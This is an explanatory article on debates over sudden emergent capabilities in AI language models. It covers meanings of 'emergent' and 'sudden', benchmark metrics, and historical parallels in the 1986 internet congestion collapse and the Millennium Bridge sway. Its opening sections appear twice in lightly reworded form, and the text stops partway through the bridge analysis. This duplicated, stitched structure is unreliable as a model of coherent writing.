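# How warnings about sudden emergent capabilities in AI systems have been received

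## What is meant by a sudden emergent capability

A sudden emergent capability is an ability that an artificial intelligence (AI) system gains abruptly and that nobody designed or expected. Since about 2021 the phrase has mostly referred to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn from huge amounts of text. Some researchers and developers warn that a dangerous ability, such as breaking into computer networks unaided, could appear this way before anyone has prepared for it. Others say that the sudden gains result from how researchers measure performance, or that the people giving the warnings exaggerate. The worry is older than language models, as engineers had unpleasant surprises from computer networks and bridges decades earlier.

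Much of the disagreement is about words. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, found that journalists, researchers and members of the US Congress were discussing "emergent capabilities" while confused about what the term meant. In this debate, "emergent" has three common meanings and "sudden" has another three. People can easily show that an ability is emergent in one sense and then draw a conclusion that requires a different one.

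### How researchers measure a language model

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. These start out random. A training program feeds the network text, has it predict the next word or word fragment (a "token"), and adjusts the parameters to make the right token more probable. Programmers write this procedure, but the model usually learns things they did not write in, such as the rules of grammar and the fact that apples grow on trees.

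Scale means the size of the model and the amount of data and computation used to train it. Loss is the model's average error in predicting text, so lower is better. In the usual formula, the loss on one token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, which is about 0.69 if that probability was one half and about 0.11 if it was nine tenths. As scale grows, loss falls smoothly and by amounts that researchers can estimate beforehand, and they call these regularities scaling laws.

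Most people outside a laboratory care about whether a model can add, write software or give sound legal advice more than they care about its loss. Researchers test such abilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, and score the model's outputs using a rule called a metric. Exact match, a very common metric, gives credit only for a completely correct answer. If the question is 347 + 285, the correct answer is 632, and 633 scores zero, the same as an answer that is nowhere close. Metrics of this kind are called thresholded. A continuous metric changes gradually as the outputs improve. An example is the probability that the model gives to 632, which might rise from 1% to 5% to 20% while the exact-match score stays at zero. Neither kind of metric is the "true" one. As CSET points out, a model that can almost do a task is often little more useful than one that cannot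 do it at all, and in those cases the all-or-nothing score is what matters in practice.

### Three meanings of "emergent"

The oldest meaning comes from philosophy. In *Of the Composition of Causes*, a chapter of a treatise on logic first published in 1843, John Stuart Mill distinguished effects that add up from effects that do not. A body pushed north by one force and east by another ends up where it would have gone had the forces acted in turn. But when hydrogen and oxygen combine, the water shows no trace of the properties of either gas. Mill also saw that a cause can grow gradually while its effect changes in kind. In his hypothetical example, a certain quantity of heat makes a body expand, double the quantity melts it, and triple the quantity decomposes it, with no ratio connecting the three effects.

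George Henry Lewes introduced the term "emergent" in *Resultants and Emergents* (1875). He called an effect a "resultant" if we can trace its components and an "emergent" if we cannot follow the steps that produce it. Water, for example, counts as an emergent only until someone expresses the process that forms it in a mathematical formula. In *Mechanism & Its Alternatives* (1925), C. D. Broad used a much stronger definition, under which nobody could deduce the behaviour of the whole, even in theory, from complete knowledge of the parts. He imagined a "mathematical archangel" who could see atoms and never miscalculated. If chemistry was emergent in Broad's sense, even the archangel could not predict the properties of silver chloride without having observed a sample.

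Chemistry turned out not to be emergent in that sense. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergence* recounts that quantum mechanics began to explain chemical bonding in the late 1920s, which undercut Broad's best examples. Philosophers now distinguish strong emergence, which is roughly Broad's, from weak emergence, where the behaviour of the whole is merely unpredicted or unexpected given what we know of the parts. No argument in the AI debate depends on strong emergence. Confident claims that something cannot be predicted can still be wrong, as they were about chemistry shortly before people started predicting it.

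*More Is Different*, by the physicist Philip Anderson (1972), brought the idea into modern science. Anderson accepted that everything obeys the same fundamental laws but denied that we can therefore reconstruct the world from them. He argued that new properties appear at each level of complexity, and that understanding them takes research as fundamental as any other. Physicists had every law they needed to explain superconductivity, the flow of current without resistance, for 30 years before they explained it.

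Anderson's first example is the ammonia molecule, a pyramid with a nitrogen atom at its tip. The nitrogen passes through the triangle of hydrogen atoms below it about 30 billion times a second, turning the pyramid inside out each time. Over time the molecule therefore favours neither orientation, as the symmetry of the underlying laws requires. Hydrogen phosphide, a similar molecule twice as heavy, flips at a tenth of that rate. Phosphorus trifluoride is heavier still, and no one had observed it flipping at a measurable rate. A sugar molecule, with some 40 atoms, never flips, and a chemist describing it can ignore the symmetry. The same laws govern all these molecules, but the useful description changes as they get larger. Anderson calls this broken symmetry, and later described it as the ability of a large collection of simple objects to abandon its own symmetry and that of the forces governing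 it (Anderson 1991).

In this series of molecules, the change is gradual. Anderson also wrote about abrupt changes called phase transitions, in which a system changes qualitatively when a gradually varied quantity passes a critical value, as when water freezes. But he wrote that these transitions are mathematically sharp only in the limit of infinitely large systems. "More is different" is a claim about new properties and the descriptions they require, and it holds whether or not the change is abrupt.

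In the complex-systems sense, "emergent" refers to a new and simpler description of the whole. People also use the word much more loosely, for any ability that nobody designed or trained the system to have. By this standard almost everything a language model does is emergent, since developers specify how it learns and then test what it has learned. CSET says that this sort of emergence is the rule in deep learning and that the popular press has exaggerated it. A voiceover on the American television programme *60 Minutes* said AI systems were "teaching themselves skills that they weren't expected to have", which no scientific definition of emergence includes. Rogers and Luccioni (2023), in *Position*, counted at least four uses of "emergent properties" in research on language models. One covers abilities that models learned from their training data without the developers knowing it.

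The last meaning is specific to machine learning. In 2022, researchers mainly at Google defined an emergent ability as one that is absent in smaller models, present in larger ones, and impossible to predict by extrapolating from the smaller models. They drew on the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, who had drawn on Anderson. A term from physics about levels of description thus came to describe how benchmark scores change as models get larger.

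In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), of the Santa Fe Institute, a centre for the study of complex systems, argue that most claims of emergence in language models have little to do with any technical sense of the word. Their standard example of emergence is a fluid, which can be described by the position and momentum of every molecule or by a few bulk quantities such as pressure and total mass. The shorter description predicts what the fluid will do without tracking the molecules. In their view, emergence requires at least a description of this kind, and an abrupt change is neither necessary nor sufficient. For example, a computer program that works only once its last control loop is added goes from useless to useful in one step, but this is not emergence.

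They also distinguish two kinds of emergence, which makes the test harder for AI to pass. In "knowledge-out" emergence, many simple and nearly identical parts following simple rules produce something complex, as atoms produce a crystal. In "knowledge-in" emergence, the system has extracted its structure from a complex environment, as brains, economies and language models do. Training adjusts each component of a language model individually, using text that already contains a great deal of human knowledge, so an impressive ability may simply reproduce that knowledge. Showing emergence in such a system requires finding a compact internal mechanism that accounts for the behaviour.

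One group of researchers trained a network only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello and found that it had formed an internal representation of the board, which nobody had built in. This is closer to the complex-systems sense of emergence than most benchmark jumps are, and it involved no increase in scale. Krakauer and colleagues do not consider the finding settled, because a later study described the supposed model of the board as a large collection of rules of thumb, and the evidence that the network relied on it to predict moves was weak.

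The philosopher Vladímír Havlík (2025) does not accept so strict a test. In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, he argues that these abilities are as emergent as anything in physics or biology. A network can recognise a cat, although no single neuron or layer in it can, and in practice no one can work out the ability from the arithmetic of the neurons. On his view, disputes about metrics overlook this. I do not think anyone in the debate would deny his premises. They establish that the whole has abilities that its parts lack, which is a reasonable definition of emergence, but they leave open whether the network can be described more simply. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, use the stricter test and report that most of the 137 abilities on the best-known list have not been tested against it.

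## What is meant by a sudden emergent capability

A sudden emergent capability is an ability that an artificial intelligence (AI) system gains abruptly, without anyone designing or expecting it. Since about 2021 the phrase has mostly referred to the abilities of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn from huge amounts of text. Some researchers and developers warn that a dangerous ability, such as breaking into computer networks unaided, could appear this way before anyone has prepared for it. Others respond that the jumps result from how researchers score the systems, or that the people giving the warnings exaggerate. The worry is older than language models, as computer networks and bridges unpleasantly surprised engineers decades ago.

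Much of the disagreement is about words. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, found that journalists, researchers and even members of the US Congress were discussing "emergent capabilities" amid confusion about what the term meant. "Emergent" has three common meanings in this debate, and "sudden" has another three. People can easily show that an ability is emergent in one sense and then draw a conclusion that depends on a different sense.

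### How researchers measure a language model

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. These start out random. A training program feeds the network text, has it predict the next word or word fragment (a "token"), and adjusts the parameters slightly to make the right token more probable. Programmers write this procedure, but a trained model has usually also learned things they did not write into it, such as the rules of grammar and the fact that apples grow on trees.

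Scale means the size of the model, the amount of its training data and the amount of computation used to train it. Loss is the model's average error when predicting text, so lower is better. The loss on one token is usually calculated as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, which is about 0.69 if that probability was one half and about 0.11 if it was nine tenths. As scale grows, loss falls smoothly and by amounts that researchers can estimate beforehand. They call these regularities scaling laws.

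Few people outside a laboratory care about loss. They want to know whether a model can add, write software or give sound legal advice. Researchers test such abilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, and use a rule called a metric to turn the model's outputs into a score. Exact match, a very common metric, is thresholded, meaning that it gives credit only for complete success. If the question is 347 + 285, the correct answer is 632, and an answer of 633 scores zero, just as an unrelated word would. A continuous metric changes gradually as the outputs improve. For example, the probability that the model gives to 632 might rise from 1% to 5% to 20% while the exact-match score stays at zero. Neither kind of metric is more correct than the other. As CSET points out, a model that can almost do a task is often little more useful than one that cannot do it at all, and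 in such cases the all-or-nothing score may be the one that matters in practice.

### Three meanings of "emergent"

The oldest meaning comes from philosophy. In *Of the Composition of Causes*, a chapter of his 1843 treatise on logic, John Stuart Mill distinguished effects that add up from effects that do not. A body pushed north by one force and east by another ends up where it would have gone had the forces acted in turn. But when hydrogen and oxygen combine, the water shows no trace of the properties of either gas. Mill also saw that a cause can grow gradually while its effect changes in kind. In his hypothetical example, a certain quantity of heat makes a body expand, double the quantity melts it and triple the quantity decomposes it, with no ratio connecting the three effects.

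The word "emergent" comes from George Henry Lewes's *Resultants and Emergents* (1875). Lewes called an effect a "resultant" if we can trace it back to its components and an "emergent" if we cannot follow the steps. By this definition, water is an emergent only until somebody puts the process that forms it into a mathematical formula. C. D. Broad's *Mechanism & Its Alternatives* (1925) used the term in a much stronger sense, for behaviour of the whole that nobody could deduce, even in theory, from complete knowledge of the parts. Broad imagined a "mathematical archangel" who could see atoms and do any calculation. If chemistry was emergent in his sense, even the archangel could not predict the properties of silver chloride without having observed a sample.

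Chemistry turned out not to be emergent in that sense. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergence* recounts that quantum mechanics began to explain chemical bonding in the late 1920s, which ended such claims. Philosophers now distinguish strong emergence, which is roughly Broad's, from weak emergence, where the behaviour of the whole is merely unpredicted or unexpected given what we know of the parts. Nobody in the AI debate needs to claim strong emergence, but the chemistry episode is a reason for caution when someone declares that an effect is beyond prediction.

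The physicist Philip Anderson made the idea widely known among scientists in *More Is Different* (1972). He accepted that everything obeys the same fundamental laws but denied that we can therefore reconstruct the world from them. New properties appear at each level of complexity, and understanding them takes research as fundamental as any other. Physicists had all the laws they needed to explain superconductivity, the flow of current without resistance, 30 years before they explained it.

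Anderson's first example is the ammonia molecule, a pyramid with a nitrogen atom at its tip. The nitrogen slips through the triangle of hydrogen atoms below it about 30 billion times a second, turning the pyramid inside out each time. Over time the molecule therefore favours neither orientation, as the symmetry of the underlying laws requires. Hydrogen phosphide, a similar molecule twice as heavy, flips at a tenth of that rate. No one had observed flipping at a measurable rate in phosphorus trifluoride, which is heavier still. A sugar molecule from a living organism, with some 40 atoms, never flips, so a chemist describing it can ignore the symmetry. The same laws govern all these molecules, but the useful description changes. Anderson calls this broken symmetry, and later described it as the ability of a large collection of simple objects to abandon its own symmetry and that of the forces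 governing it (Anderson, 1991).

In this series of molecules the change is gradual. Anderson also wrote about abrupt changes such as phase transitions, in which a system changes qualitatively when a gradually varied quantity passes a critical value, as when water freezes. But he wrote that these transitions become mathematically sharp only in the limit of infinitely large systems. "More is different" is a claim about new properties and the descriptions they require, and it can be true whether or not those properties appear suddenly.

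People who write about AI often use "emergent" more loosely, for any ability that nobody designed or trained the system to have. By this standard almost everything a language model does is emergent, since developers specify how it learns and only afterwards test what it has learned. CSET points out that emergence of this sort is the rule in deep learning, and that the popular press has at times exaggerated the subject. A voiceover on the American television programme *60 Minutes* said AI systems were "teaching themselves skills that they weren't expected to have", which was never part of any scientific definition. Rogers and Luccioni (2023), in *Position*, counted at least four uses of "emergent properties" in research on language models. One covers abilities that the training did cover, though the developers didn't know it.

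In machine learning, the term also has a more specific meaning. In 2022 a group of researchers, mainly at Google, defined an emergent ability as one that is absent in smaller models, present in larger ones, and impossible to predict by extrapolating from the smaller models. They cited the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, who had taken inspiration from Anderson. A term about levels of description thus came to refer to how benchmark scores change with model size.

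Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), of the Santa Fe Institute, a centre for the study of complex systems, object to this in *Large Language Models and Emergence*. They argue that most claims of emergence in language models have little to do with any technical sense of the word. A fluid, for example, can be described by the position and momentum of every molecule, or by a handful of bulk quantities such as pressure and total mass. The shorter description predicts what the fluid will do without reference to the molecules. On their account, emergence requires at least a short description that can do this. An abrupt change is not required, and is not enough on its own. A computer program that works only once someone has added its last control loop becomes useful in one step, but this is not emergence in their sense.

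They also distinguish two kinds of emergence, which makes the test harder for AI. In "knowledge-out" emergence, many nearly identical parts following simple rules produce something complex, as atoms produce a crystal. In "knowledge-in" emergence, a system extracts its structure from a complex environment, as brains, economies and language models do. Training adjusts each component of a language model individually, using text that contains a great deal of human knowledge, so an impressive ability may simply reproduce that knowledge. Showing emergence in such a system requires finding a compact internal mechanism that accounts for the behaviour.

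One group of researchers trained a network only on legal moves in the board game Othello and found that it had formed an internal representation of the board, which nobody had built in. This is closer to Anderson's idea than most benchmark jumps are, and it involved no increase in scale. However, Krakauer and colleagues do not regard the finding as settled, because another study described the supposed model of the board as a large "bag of heuristics" and there was only weak evidence that the network used it to predict moves.

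The philosopher Vladimír Havlík (2025) does not accept so strict a test. In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, he argues that these abilities are emergent in the same way as phenomena in physics or biology. A network can recognise a cat though no single neuron or layer in it can, and no one can in practice work out the ability from the arithmetic of the neurons. On his view, disputes about metrics overlook this. Few of his opponents would deny these premises. They show that the network has abilities its parts lack, which is a reasonable definition of emergence, but they leave open whether a simpler description of the network exists. In their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) adopt the stricter test and report that most of the 137 abilities on the best-known list have not been tested against it.

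The Santa Fe objection has limited bearing on how seriously to take a warning. A model that can break into a hospital's network does the same damage whether it relies on a compact internal theory of software or on a million memorised tricks. The objection does rule out inferring from a jump on a benchmark that the network has gone through something like a phase transition. Even the comparison is loose, because water freezes as one quantity, temperature, changes, while "scale" combines billions of interdependent parameters and a vast body of text.

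### Three meanings of "sudden"

A change can be discontinuous in scale. Suppose a developer trains models with 1, 10 and 100 units of computation, and they score 2%, 3% and 80% on some benchmark. These results can't show whether the score jumped or rose steeply, because no model was trained with between 10 and 100 units. If further models at 20, 40 and 70 units score 10%, 30% and 60%, the curve was steep but continuous. A real discontinuity would remain however closely spaced the models were, with a score of, say, 3% at 50 units and 80% at 50.1. Developers rarely have results that finely spaced because training large models is expensive.

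A discontinuity need not produce anything new in kind. *Emergence* (McKenzie, 2025), a physicist's review of the concept across the sciences, gives the example of boiling, in which the density of water drops abruptly although liquid and gas differ only in degree. The liquid can also become gas without a jump if temperature and pressure are changed along a different path. Other materials, including glasses, acquire new properties through a smooth crossover.

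A change can also be fast in calendar time even when the score rises smoothly with computation. If an ability's score rises by 8 points with every doubling of computation, getting from 10% to 90% takes ten doublings, or about a thousand times the computation. That takes a decade, in full view, if developers double their computation every year, but only ten months if they double it every month. If a company goes straight to a model that uses a thousand times the computation, the whole increase arrives in one release.

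Finally, a change can be unpredicted. If forecasters expect next year's best model to score 15% and it scores 50%, they are surprised, whether or not scores had been rising smoothly. When Steinhardt ran forecasting competitions with real money at stake, the predictions made in 2021 fell far short of what models did in 2022, though the next year's predictions were much more accurate. McKenzie classes discontinuity as an objective characteristic of a system and unpredictability as a subjective one, because it depends on the investigator. An ability can even surprise people when the model has not changed, as when users discovered that telling a model to "think step by step" could make it much better at mathematics.

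The time people have to respond runs from when they first have good reason to expect the ability to when someone can use it to do harm. Faster progress shortens this time. If an ability grows from useless to dangerous over 24 months and testers notice it a quarter of the way through, they have 18 months left. If the same growth takes four months, they have three. Failure to predict the ability also shortens the time, because preparation cannot start until somebody notices it, and if nobody tests for it before release there may be no time left. A discontinuity in scale shortens the time only indirectly, by removing the half-competent models that might have revealed the ability. If people can predict the discontinuity, they can prepare for it, as engineers do when they design boilers around the known boiling point of water.

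Months matter here because responding is slow. CSET notes that it took almost a year after the release of OpenAI's GPT-4 model for researchers to design and run trials of whether such a model helps people plan biological attacks. (It did not seem to.)

### Five questions about a warning

Arguments over warnings of this kind tend to run together matters that are better kept apart. Five questions help to separate them.

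1. What did the warning concern? "Models may improve quickly" and "a model may gain a dangerous ability that no test on smaller models would reveal" are different claims, and evidence for one may be no evidence for the other.
2. Who gave it? Expertise matters, and so do interests. A company that warns about its own product may be candid, or may be advertising how powerful the product is.
3. On what evidence? Someone may have watched the behaviour in a working system, extrapolated it from a trend, or reasoned by analogy with something else.
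4. How did others argue their replies? Some critics dispute the measurement, others the danger. The charge of alarmism, that a warning is exaggerated through error, temperament or interest, often goes to the motives of the person warning and leaves the evidence where it was.
5. What happened? If the harm never came, the warning may have been a false alarm, meaning that there was no real risk to begin with. It may also be that people acted on the warning and averted the harm, and from the outside the two can look exactly alike.

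## The internet's congestion collapse, 1984–1988

In January 1984 John Nagle, an engineer at Ford Aerospace, warned that the computer networks then growing into the internet could clog with repeated copies of the same data and stay clogged. He explained how this would happen, and had already caused it deliberately on his company's network. The internet clogged in this way in October 1986.

Ford's network was a good place to notice the problem. *Congestion Control in IP/TCP Internetworks* (Nagle, 1984) described it as the only private long-distance network then using IP and TCP, the internet's basic rules for exchanging data. It connected sites in Michigan, California and England over links ranging from 1,200 to 10 million bits per second. Ford could not afford spare capacity on the long-distance links, which were often heavily loaded. Most other users of IP and TCP were on the ARPANET, a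 US Defense Department network with uniform links, plenty of spare capacity and switches that could hold back a computer that sent too much. Nagle argued that these advantages had hidden the danger but would no longer be enough, because the ARPANET had just split in two and other kinds of networks were connecting to it.

### How the network clogs

Computers on such a network divide their data into packets. A sending computer keeps a copy of each packet until the receiver acknowledges it, and if no acknowledgement arrives before a timer runs out, it sends the packet again. Machines called gateways pass packets from one network to the next. They hold packets in memory while the outgoing line is busy, and discard them when the memory is full.

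Suppose a gateway can forward 100 packets a second and hold up to 1,000 in its queue. Ten computers are sending files through it. Each keeps ten packets in transit and sends a new one whenever an acknowledgement comes back, so at most 100 packets are waiting and each gets through within a second. The computers resend a packet only if it hasn't been acknowledged after two seconds, so they resend nothing, and all 100 packets forwarded each second are new.

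Now fifteen more computers start sending files. With 250 packets in transit, each one waits 2.5 seconds, but its sender transmits a second copy after two. Two copies of every packet would make 500 packets and a five-second wait, which is long enough for each sender to transmit a third. The queue grows until the gateway's memory is full and the wait is ten seconds. By then a sender transmits each packet about five times before an acknowledgement arrives. The gateway discards roughly one of the five copies for lack of room, and three of the four it forwards are duplicates. It still forwards 100 packets a second, but only about 25 are new. All 100 would have been new if the computers had waited three seconds instead of two before resending.

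Nagle wrote that "this condition is stable." At least one copy of each packet eventually arrives, so most connections survive and the computers keep sending. In the example, every file also takes about four times as long to transfer, so the computers that caused the congestion are still on the network when others join them. Engineers now use the term metastable failure for a breakdown that sustains itself after its trigger has gone.

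Nagle pointed out that adding memory to the gateways would delay the collapse but make it worse, because an even larger share of the traffic would be duplicates. With room for 2,000 packets, the gateway in the example would have a 20-second queue and forward only about 12 new packets a second.

No component in this example is faulty. The gateway discards only packets it has no room for, and receivers acknowledge the packets that reach them. Senders resend unacknowledged data because TCP has to work on lines that lose packets. But congestion delays acknowledgements, and a sender cannot distinguish a late acknowledgement from a lost packet, so it also resends data that was not lost.

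Real timers adapted to measured delays, but Nagle noted that a sudden load could lengthen the delays faster than computers updated their measurements. In *Congestion Avoidance and Control* (1988), Van Jacobson and Michael Karels wrote that the timer setting suggested in the TCP standard, about twice the average round-trip time, works only up to about 30% of a network's capacity. Above that, a rise in load makes computers resend packets that are late but not lost. Although the factor of two came from the standard itself, Jacobson and Karels put much of the blame on the programs that implemented the protocols, because the "obvious" ways to write them did exactly the wrong thing under congestion.

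Some trouble came from ordinary bugs. In late 1983, a faulty computer on the ARPANET resent the same packet as fast as the network could accept it, effectively cutting off Ford's network for several hours.

### How people received the warning

The record for 1984 to 1986 is thin. Nagle's memo was published as a "Request for Comments", part of a series that internet engineers used for proposals as well as standards, and it specified no standards. *RFC 896 Now Available* (Postel, 1984) announced it in March 1984. One critic replied in print that the cures were adequate "band-aids" but that the real fault lay in ARPANET technology. The critic was complaining that Nagle had not gone far enough, and did not accuse him of alarmism.

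Some people adopted part of Nagle's advice. When someone types over a network, each character can travel alone in a packet of 41 bytes, 40 of which are addressing and control information. Nagle's remedy, which took one or two lines of code, was to hold back new data until the receiver had acknowledged the earlier data, so that characters typed in the meantime would travel together. On a link with a five-second round trip, a person typing five characters a second for five seconds would generate two packets instead of 25. In *TCP congestion fix*, in November 1985, Nagle was still urging people to repair 4.2BSD, a version of Berkeley's Unix operating system, and warning that unrepaired machines would make slow links unusable. He added that the next version, 4.3BSD, had a better solution.

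He also kept warning about the larger problem. A month later, in *On Packet Switches With Infinite Storage*, Nagle (1985) wrote that most existing networks of this type "behave badly under overload". He was in a position to be heard, since the Gateway Algorithms Task Force, a forerunner of the body that now sets internet standards, listed him among the members at its January 1986 meeting.

Several engineers of the period discussed the episode on a mailing list in 2014. Bob Braden (2014), in *internet-history Digest, Vol 84, Issue 11*, recalled that they had known of Nagle's conclusions at the time, but that he had not read the memo itself until a few months before he posted. Braden (2014), in *internet-history Digest, Vol 84, Issue 10*, wrote that congestion control had "seemed more an academic problem" until the collapses began. The network was growing exponentially, its routing tables kept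 overflowing, and nobody knew how to cure congestion anyway. Noel Chiappa (2014), also in *Issue 11*, thought they had probably paid too little attention to Nagle's work, and apologised to him.

John Day (2014), in the same issue, objected that it "wasn't just Nagle", as researchers had been studying congestion since the early 1970s. That makes the neglect harder to attribute to ignorance of the subject. But Chiappa (2014), in *internet-history Digest, Vol 84, Issue 4*, wrote that although the engineers understood that congestion mattered, as far as he remembered they had not clearly foreseen so severe a collapse. These are memories from almost thirty years later, but they are unflattering to the people who offered them, which makes them somewhat more credible. None of them describes anyone dismissing Nagle as an alarmist.

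Heeding Nagle's warning may not have been enough to prevent the collapse. For congestion in general, he recommended that gateways tell computers to slow down, using a message called a source quench, once about half of a gateway's memory was full. This worked at Ford, which had written or heavily modified the software on all its own machines. Braden later called source quench "completely broken" as a mechanism for the internet. Chiappa disagreed, and took Nagle's results as evidence that the signal was sound and that the computers' response to it needed fixing.

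### The collapse and the repair

In October 1986 the flow of data between the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California at Berkeley, 400 yards apart, fell from 32 kilobits per second to 40 bits per second. A page of 2,000 characters, which had taken half a second to send, would take almost seven minutes. Jacobson and Karels, who worked at the two sites, called this the first of a series of "congestion collapses" and credited the phrase to Nagle.

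Their repair started from a principle they called conservation of packets. Once a connection is running at full capacity, it should put a new packet into the network only when an old one has left. Acknowledgements tell the sender when that has happened, so they can serve as a clock. The new software applied the principle in several ways:

- A connection starts with one packet in transit and adds another for each acknowledgement. The number doubles with every round trip, where previously a computer might have sent everything at once. Nagle suggested the name for this, "slow-start".
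- The timer takes account of how much the round-trip time varies as well as its average, so that senders rarely mistake a late packet for a lost one.
- If a packet needs resending more than once, the sender waits exponentially longer each time.
- When a timer does run out, the sender treats this as a sign of congestion and halves the number of packets it allows in transit. While all goes well, it raises the number by about one per round trip.

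The last rule is deliberately asymmetric. Jacobson and Karels observed that a network is easy to saturate and slow to recover, so overestimating the available capacity does more harm than underestimating it.

Their simple model also shows how a gradual increase in traffic can end in an abrupt failure. The load in each short interval is *L*ᵢ = *N* + *γL*ᵢ₋₁, where *N* is new traffic and *γ* is the fraction of the previous load that carries over, including through resending. If *γ* stays at 0.5, the load settles at twice the new traffic, and at 0.9 it settles at ten times. Above 1, the queues grow exponentially until memory runs out. A small increase in *γ* past 1 is therefore enough to turn a stable load into one that keeps growing. Someone who understands this feedback can know that the threshold exists without being able to predict the month in which traffic will cross it, which was roughly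 Nagle's position in 1984.

To test the repair, Jacobson and Karels had four machines at one site send a megabyte each to four machines at another, over one shared link. With the old software, 4,000 of the 11,000 packets were retransmissions, and useful data filled 75% of the link's capacity. With the new software, 89 of 8,281 packets were retransmissions, and after a short adjustment period the transfers used the link's full capacity.

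### Emergence as an engineering hazard

Jacobson and Karels thanked Jeffrey Mogul, an engineer at the computer company DEC, for the "patient prodding" without which their paper would not have existed. Mogul's 2006 paper, *Emergent (mis)behavior vs. complex software systems*, treated failures of this general type as a class and warned that engineers would face more unwanted emergent behaviour as software became more complex, interconnected and geographically spread out. The same year, C. W. Johnson's editorial "What are emergent properties and how do they affect the engineering of complex systems?" compared such properties to consciousness, which belongs to the whole system and makes little sense at the level of individual neurons.

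The US National Institute of Standards and Technology came to share the concern. It concluded that no existing science let engineers design large networks and predict their behaviour before building them (cited in John J. Johnson IV, *A General Theory of Emergence in Engineered Systems*, 2016).

In *On Emergent Misbehavior*, John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, suspected that "emergence" was "more glitter than substance" in this context. He noted that Mogul's examples mostly concern systems that become slow or unfair without failing outright, such as routers that become synchronized. He thought the causes of emergent misbehaviour "all come down to ignorance" of what the system should do, what its components can do, or how they interact.

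Rushby showed how even careful engineers can miss this. Suppose they prove that components A and B together have one property, and that A and C together have another. When all three run at once, C may disturb the exchange between A and B, so the property proved for that pair no longer holds, although A and B are behaving correctly. On the internet, A and B could be a sender and a receiver that exchange data reliably, and C everyone else on the line. Engineers may also fail to require a property because it makes sense only for the whole system. One such property is that most packets on the network should be new, which no single sender can check.

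He proposed searching systematically for what the designers do not know, blocking or monitoring unplanned interactions, and building systems that can adapt to unforeseen events. These remedies would probably have helped in 1986, but ignorance of the interaction does not fully explain that collapse. Nagle had described the interaction in print almost three years earlier, and his colleagues knew his conclusions, but they lacked a reason to put it ahead of their other emergencies and a fix they trusted.

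Stepney, Polack and Turner (2006), in *Engineering Emergence*, rejected any definition of emergence that depends on the observer's surprise or ignorance. In the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, "gliders" are patterns that move although no cell does. If emergence required surprise, gliders would be emergent only the first time someone saw them. Their test, like Anderson's, is whether the whole needs new concepts to describe it. A computer's memory qualifies, because it consists of logic gates connected in loops. People design computer memory, so emergence need not be accidental, and engineers can try to build in the emergent properties they want and keep out the others.

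The usual rigorous approach is to turn a specification into a working design step by step and prove each step correct, but this fails when the specification and the parts need very different concepts. Stepney and colleagues proposed an alternative, which they illustrated mainly with simulations, but did not claim that it was reliable. They admitted that verifying a simulation does not guarantee that the real system will behave as intended, and that "much yet remains to be done".

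The repaired internet partly supports their optimism. A few lines of code on each computer, using only information that computer already had, kept the network from collapsing with nobody directing it. But Jacobson and Karels found those rules after the failure, by studying a network they could measure and change. They also acknowledged that the rules could not make computers share capacity fairly, because only the gateways had the information needed for that.

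## The London Millennium Bridge, 2000

The engineers of the London Millennium Bridge, by their own account, did not know that crowds had already made other bridges sway sideways, although reports of such cases had been in print for years. Nagle's colleagues, by contrast, knew his conclusions before the internet became congested. The bridge is also a clearer example than the internet of a cause that grows in small, equal steps and has an abrupt effect.

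The bridge carries pedestrians across the Thames between St Paul's Cathedral and the Tate Modern gallery. The engineering firm Arup designed it with the architects Foster and Partners and the sculptor Anthony Caro. Its cables dip only 2.3 metres over a central span of 144 metres, so it looks thin from the side. It opened on 10 June 2000. According to Ingenia's *Stabilising the London Millennium Bridge*, an article by two of Arup's engineers, up to 100,000 people crossed that day, with as many as 2,000 on the bridge at once. When the bridge was crowded, the deck swung sideways by up to about 7 centimetres on the central span, and people held on to the balustrades to stay upright. The swaying died down when the crowd thinned or stopped walking. The bridge closed on 12 June and reopened in February 2002.

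People first blamed the bridge's unusual design, but Arup's own investigation found that the design was not to blame. *The London Millennium Footbridge* (Dallard, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2001), which reported the investigation, concluded that the same thing could happen on any bridge that naturally sways fewer than about 1.3 times a second (1.3 hertz), given enough people.

### The crowd tests

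Arup had people walk on moving platforms in two university laboratories, but its engineers thought that only the bridge itself would reproduce the conditions properly. They began crowd tests there in July 2000, with 100 people. *Vibration of the London Millennium Footbridge* describes the most telling test, on the north span, which has room for perhaps 700 people. Its author, the Cambridge engineer David Newland, was independent adviser to the trust that was the bridge's main funder. The testers told people to walk steadily, at a pace that matched the span's natural sway, and to turn round at each end. They then added walkers in stages. The deck's movement increased only slightly until 166 people were walking, when it grew so violently that the testers stopped.

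From tests like this, Arup found that the average sideways force from a walker was proportional to the sideways speed of the deck, and acted in the direction the deck was already moving. A bridge's natural damping, which turns motion into heat, is also proportional to speed but acts against the motion. Each walker therefore cancels a fixed amount of damping, and Arup's engineers called pedestrians "negative dampers". The critical number of walkers is the number that cancels all of it. Angus Low, one of Dallard's co-authors, later gave the formula in a slightly more general form with a colleague, as Low and Burnton, in *Footbridge Design for Synchronous Lateral Excitation*:

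*N* = 4π*cfM* / *µk*

The symbols are listed below with their values for the north span before the repair. The first three values come from *Crowd synchrony on the Millennium Bridge* (Strogatz, Abrams and colleagues, 2005), and the last two from Low and Burnton.

- *N* is the critical number of people walking on the span.
- *c* is the damping, as a fraction of the "critical" damping that would bring a displaced deck to rest without its swinging past the middle. Here it is 0.0075.
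- *f* is the natural frequency of the sway, 1.03 hertz.
- *M* is the modal mass, the effective mass that takes part in the sway, 113,000 kilograms.
- *µ* allows for people near the ends of the span, where the deck hardly moves, having less effect than people in the middle. For walkers spread evenly along a span that bends in a sine curve, it is 0.5.
- *k* is the sideways force per walker for each metre per second of deck speed, 300 newton-seconds per metre.

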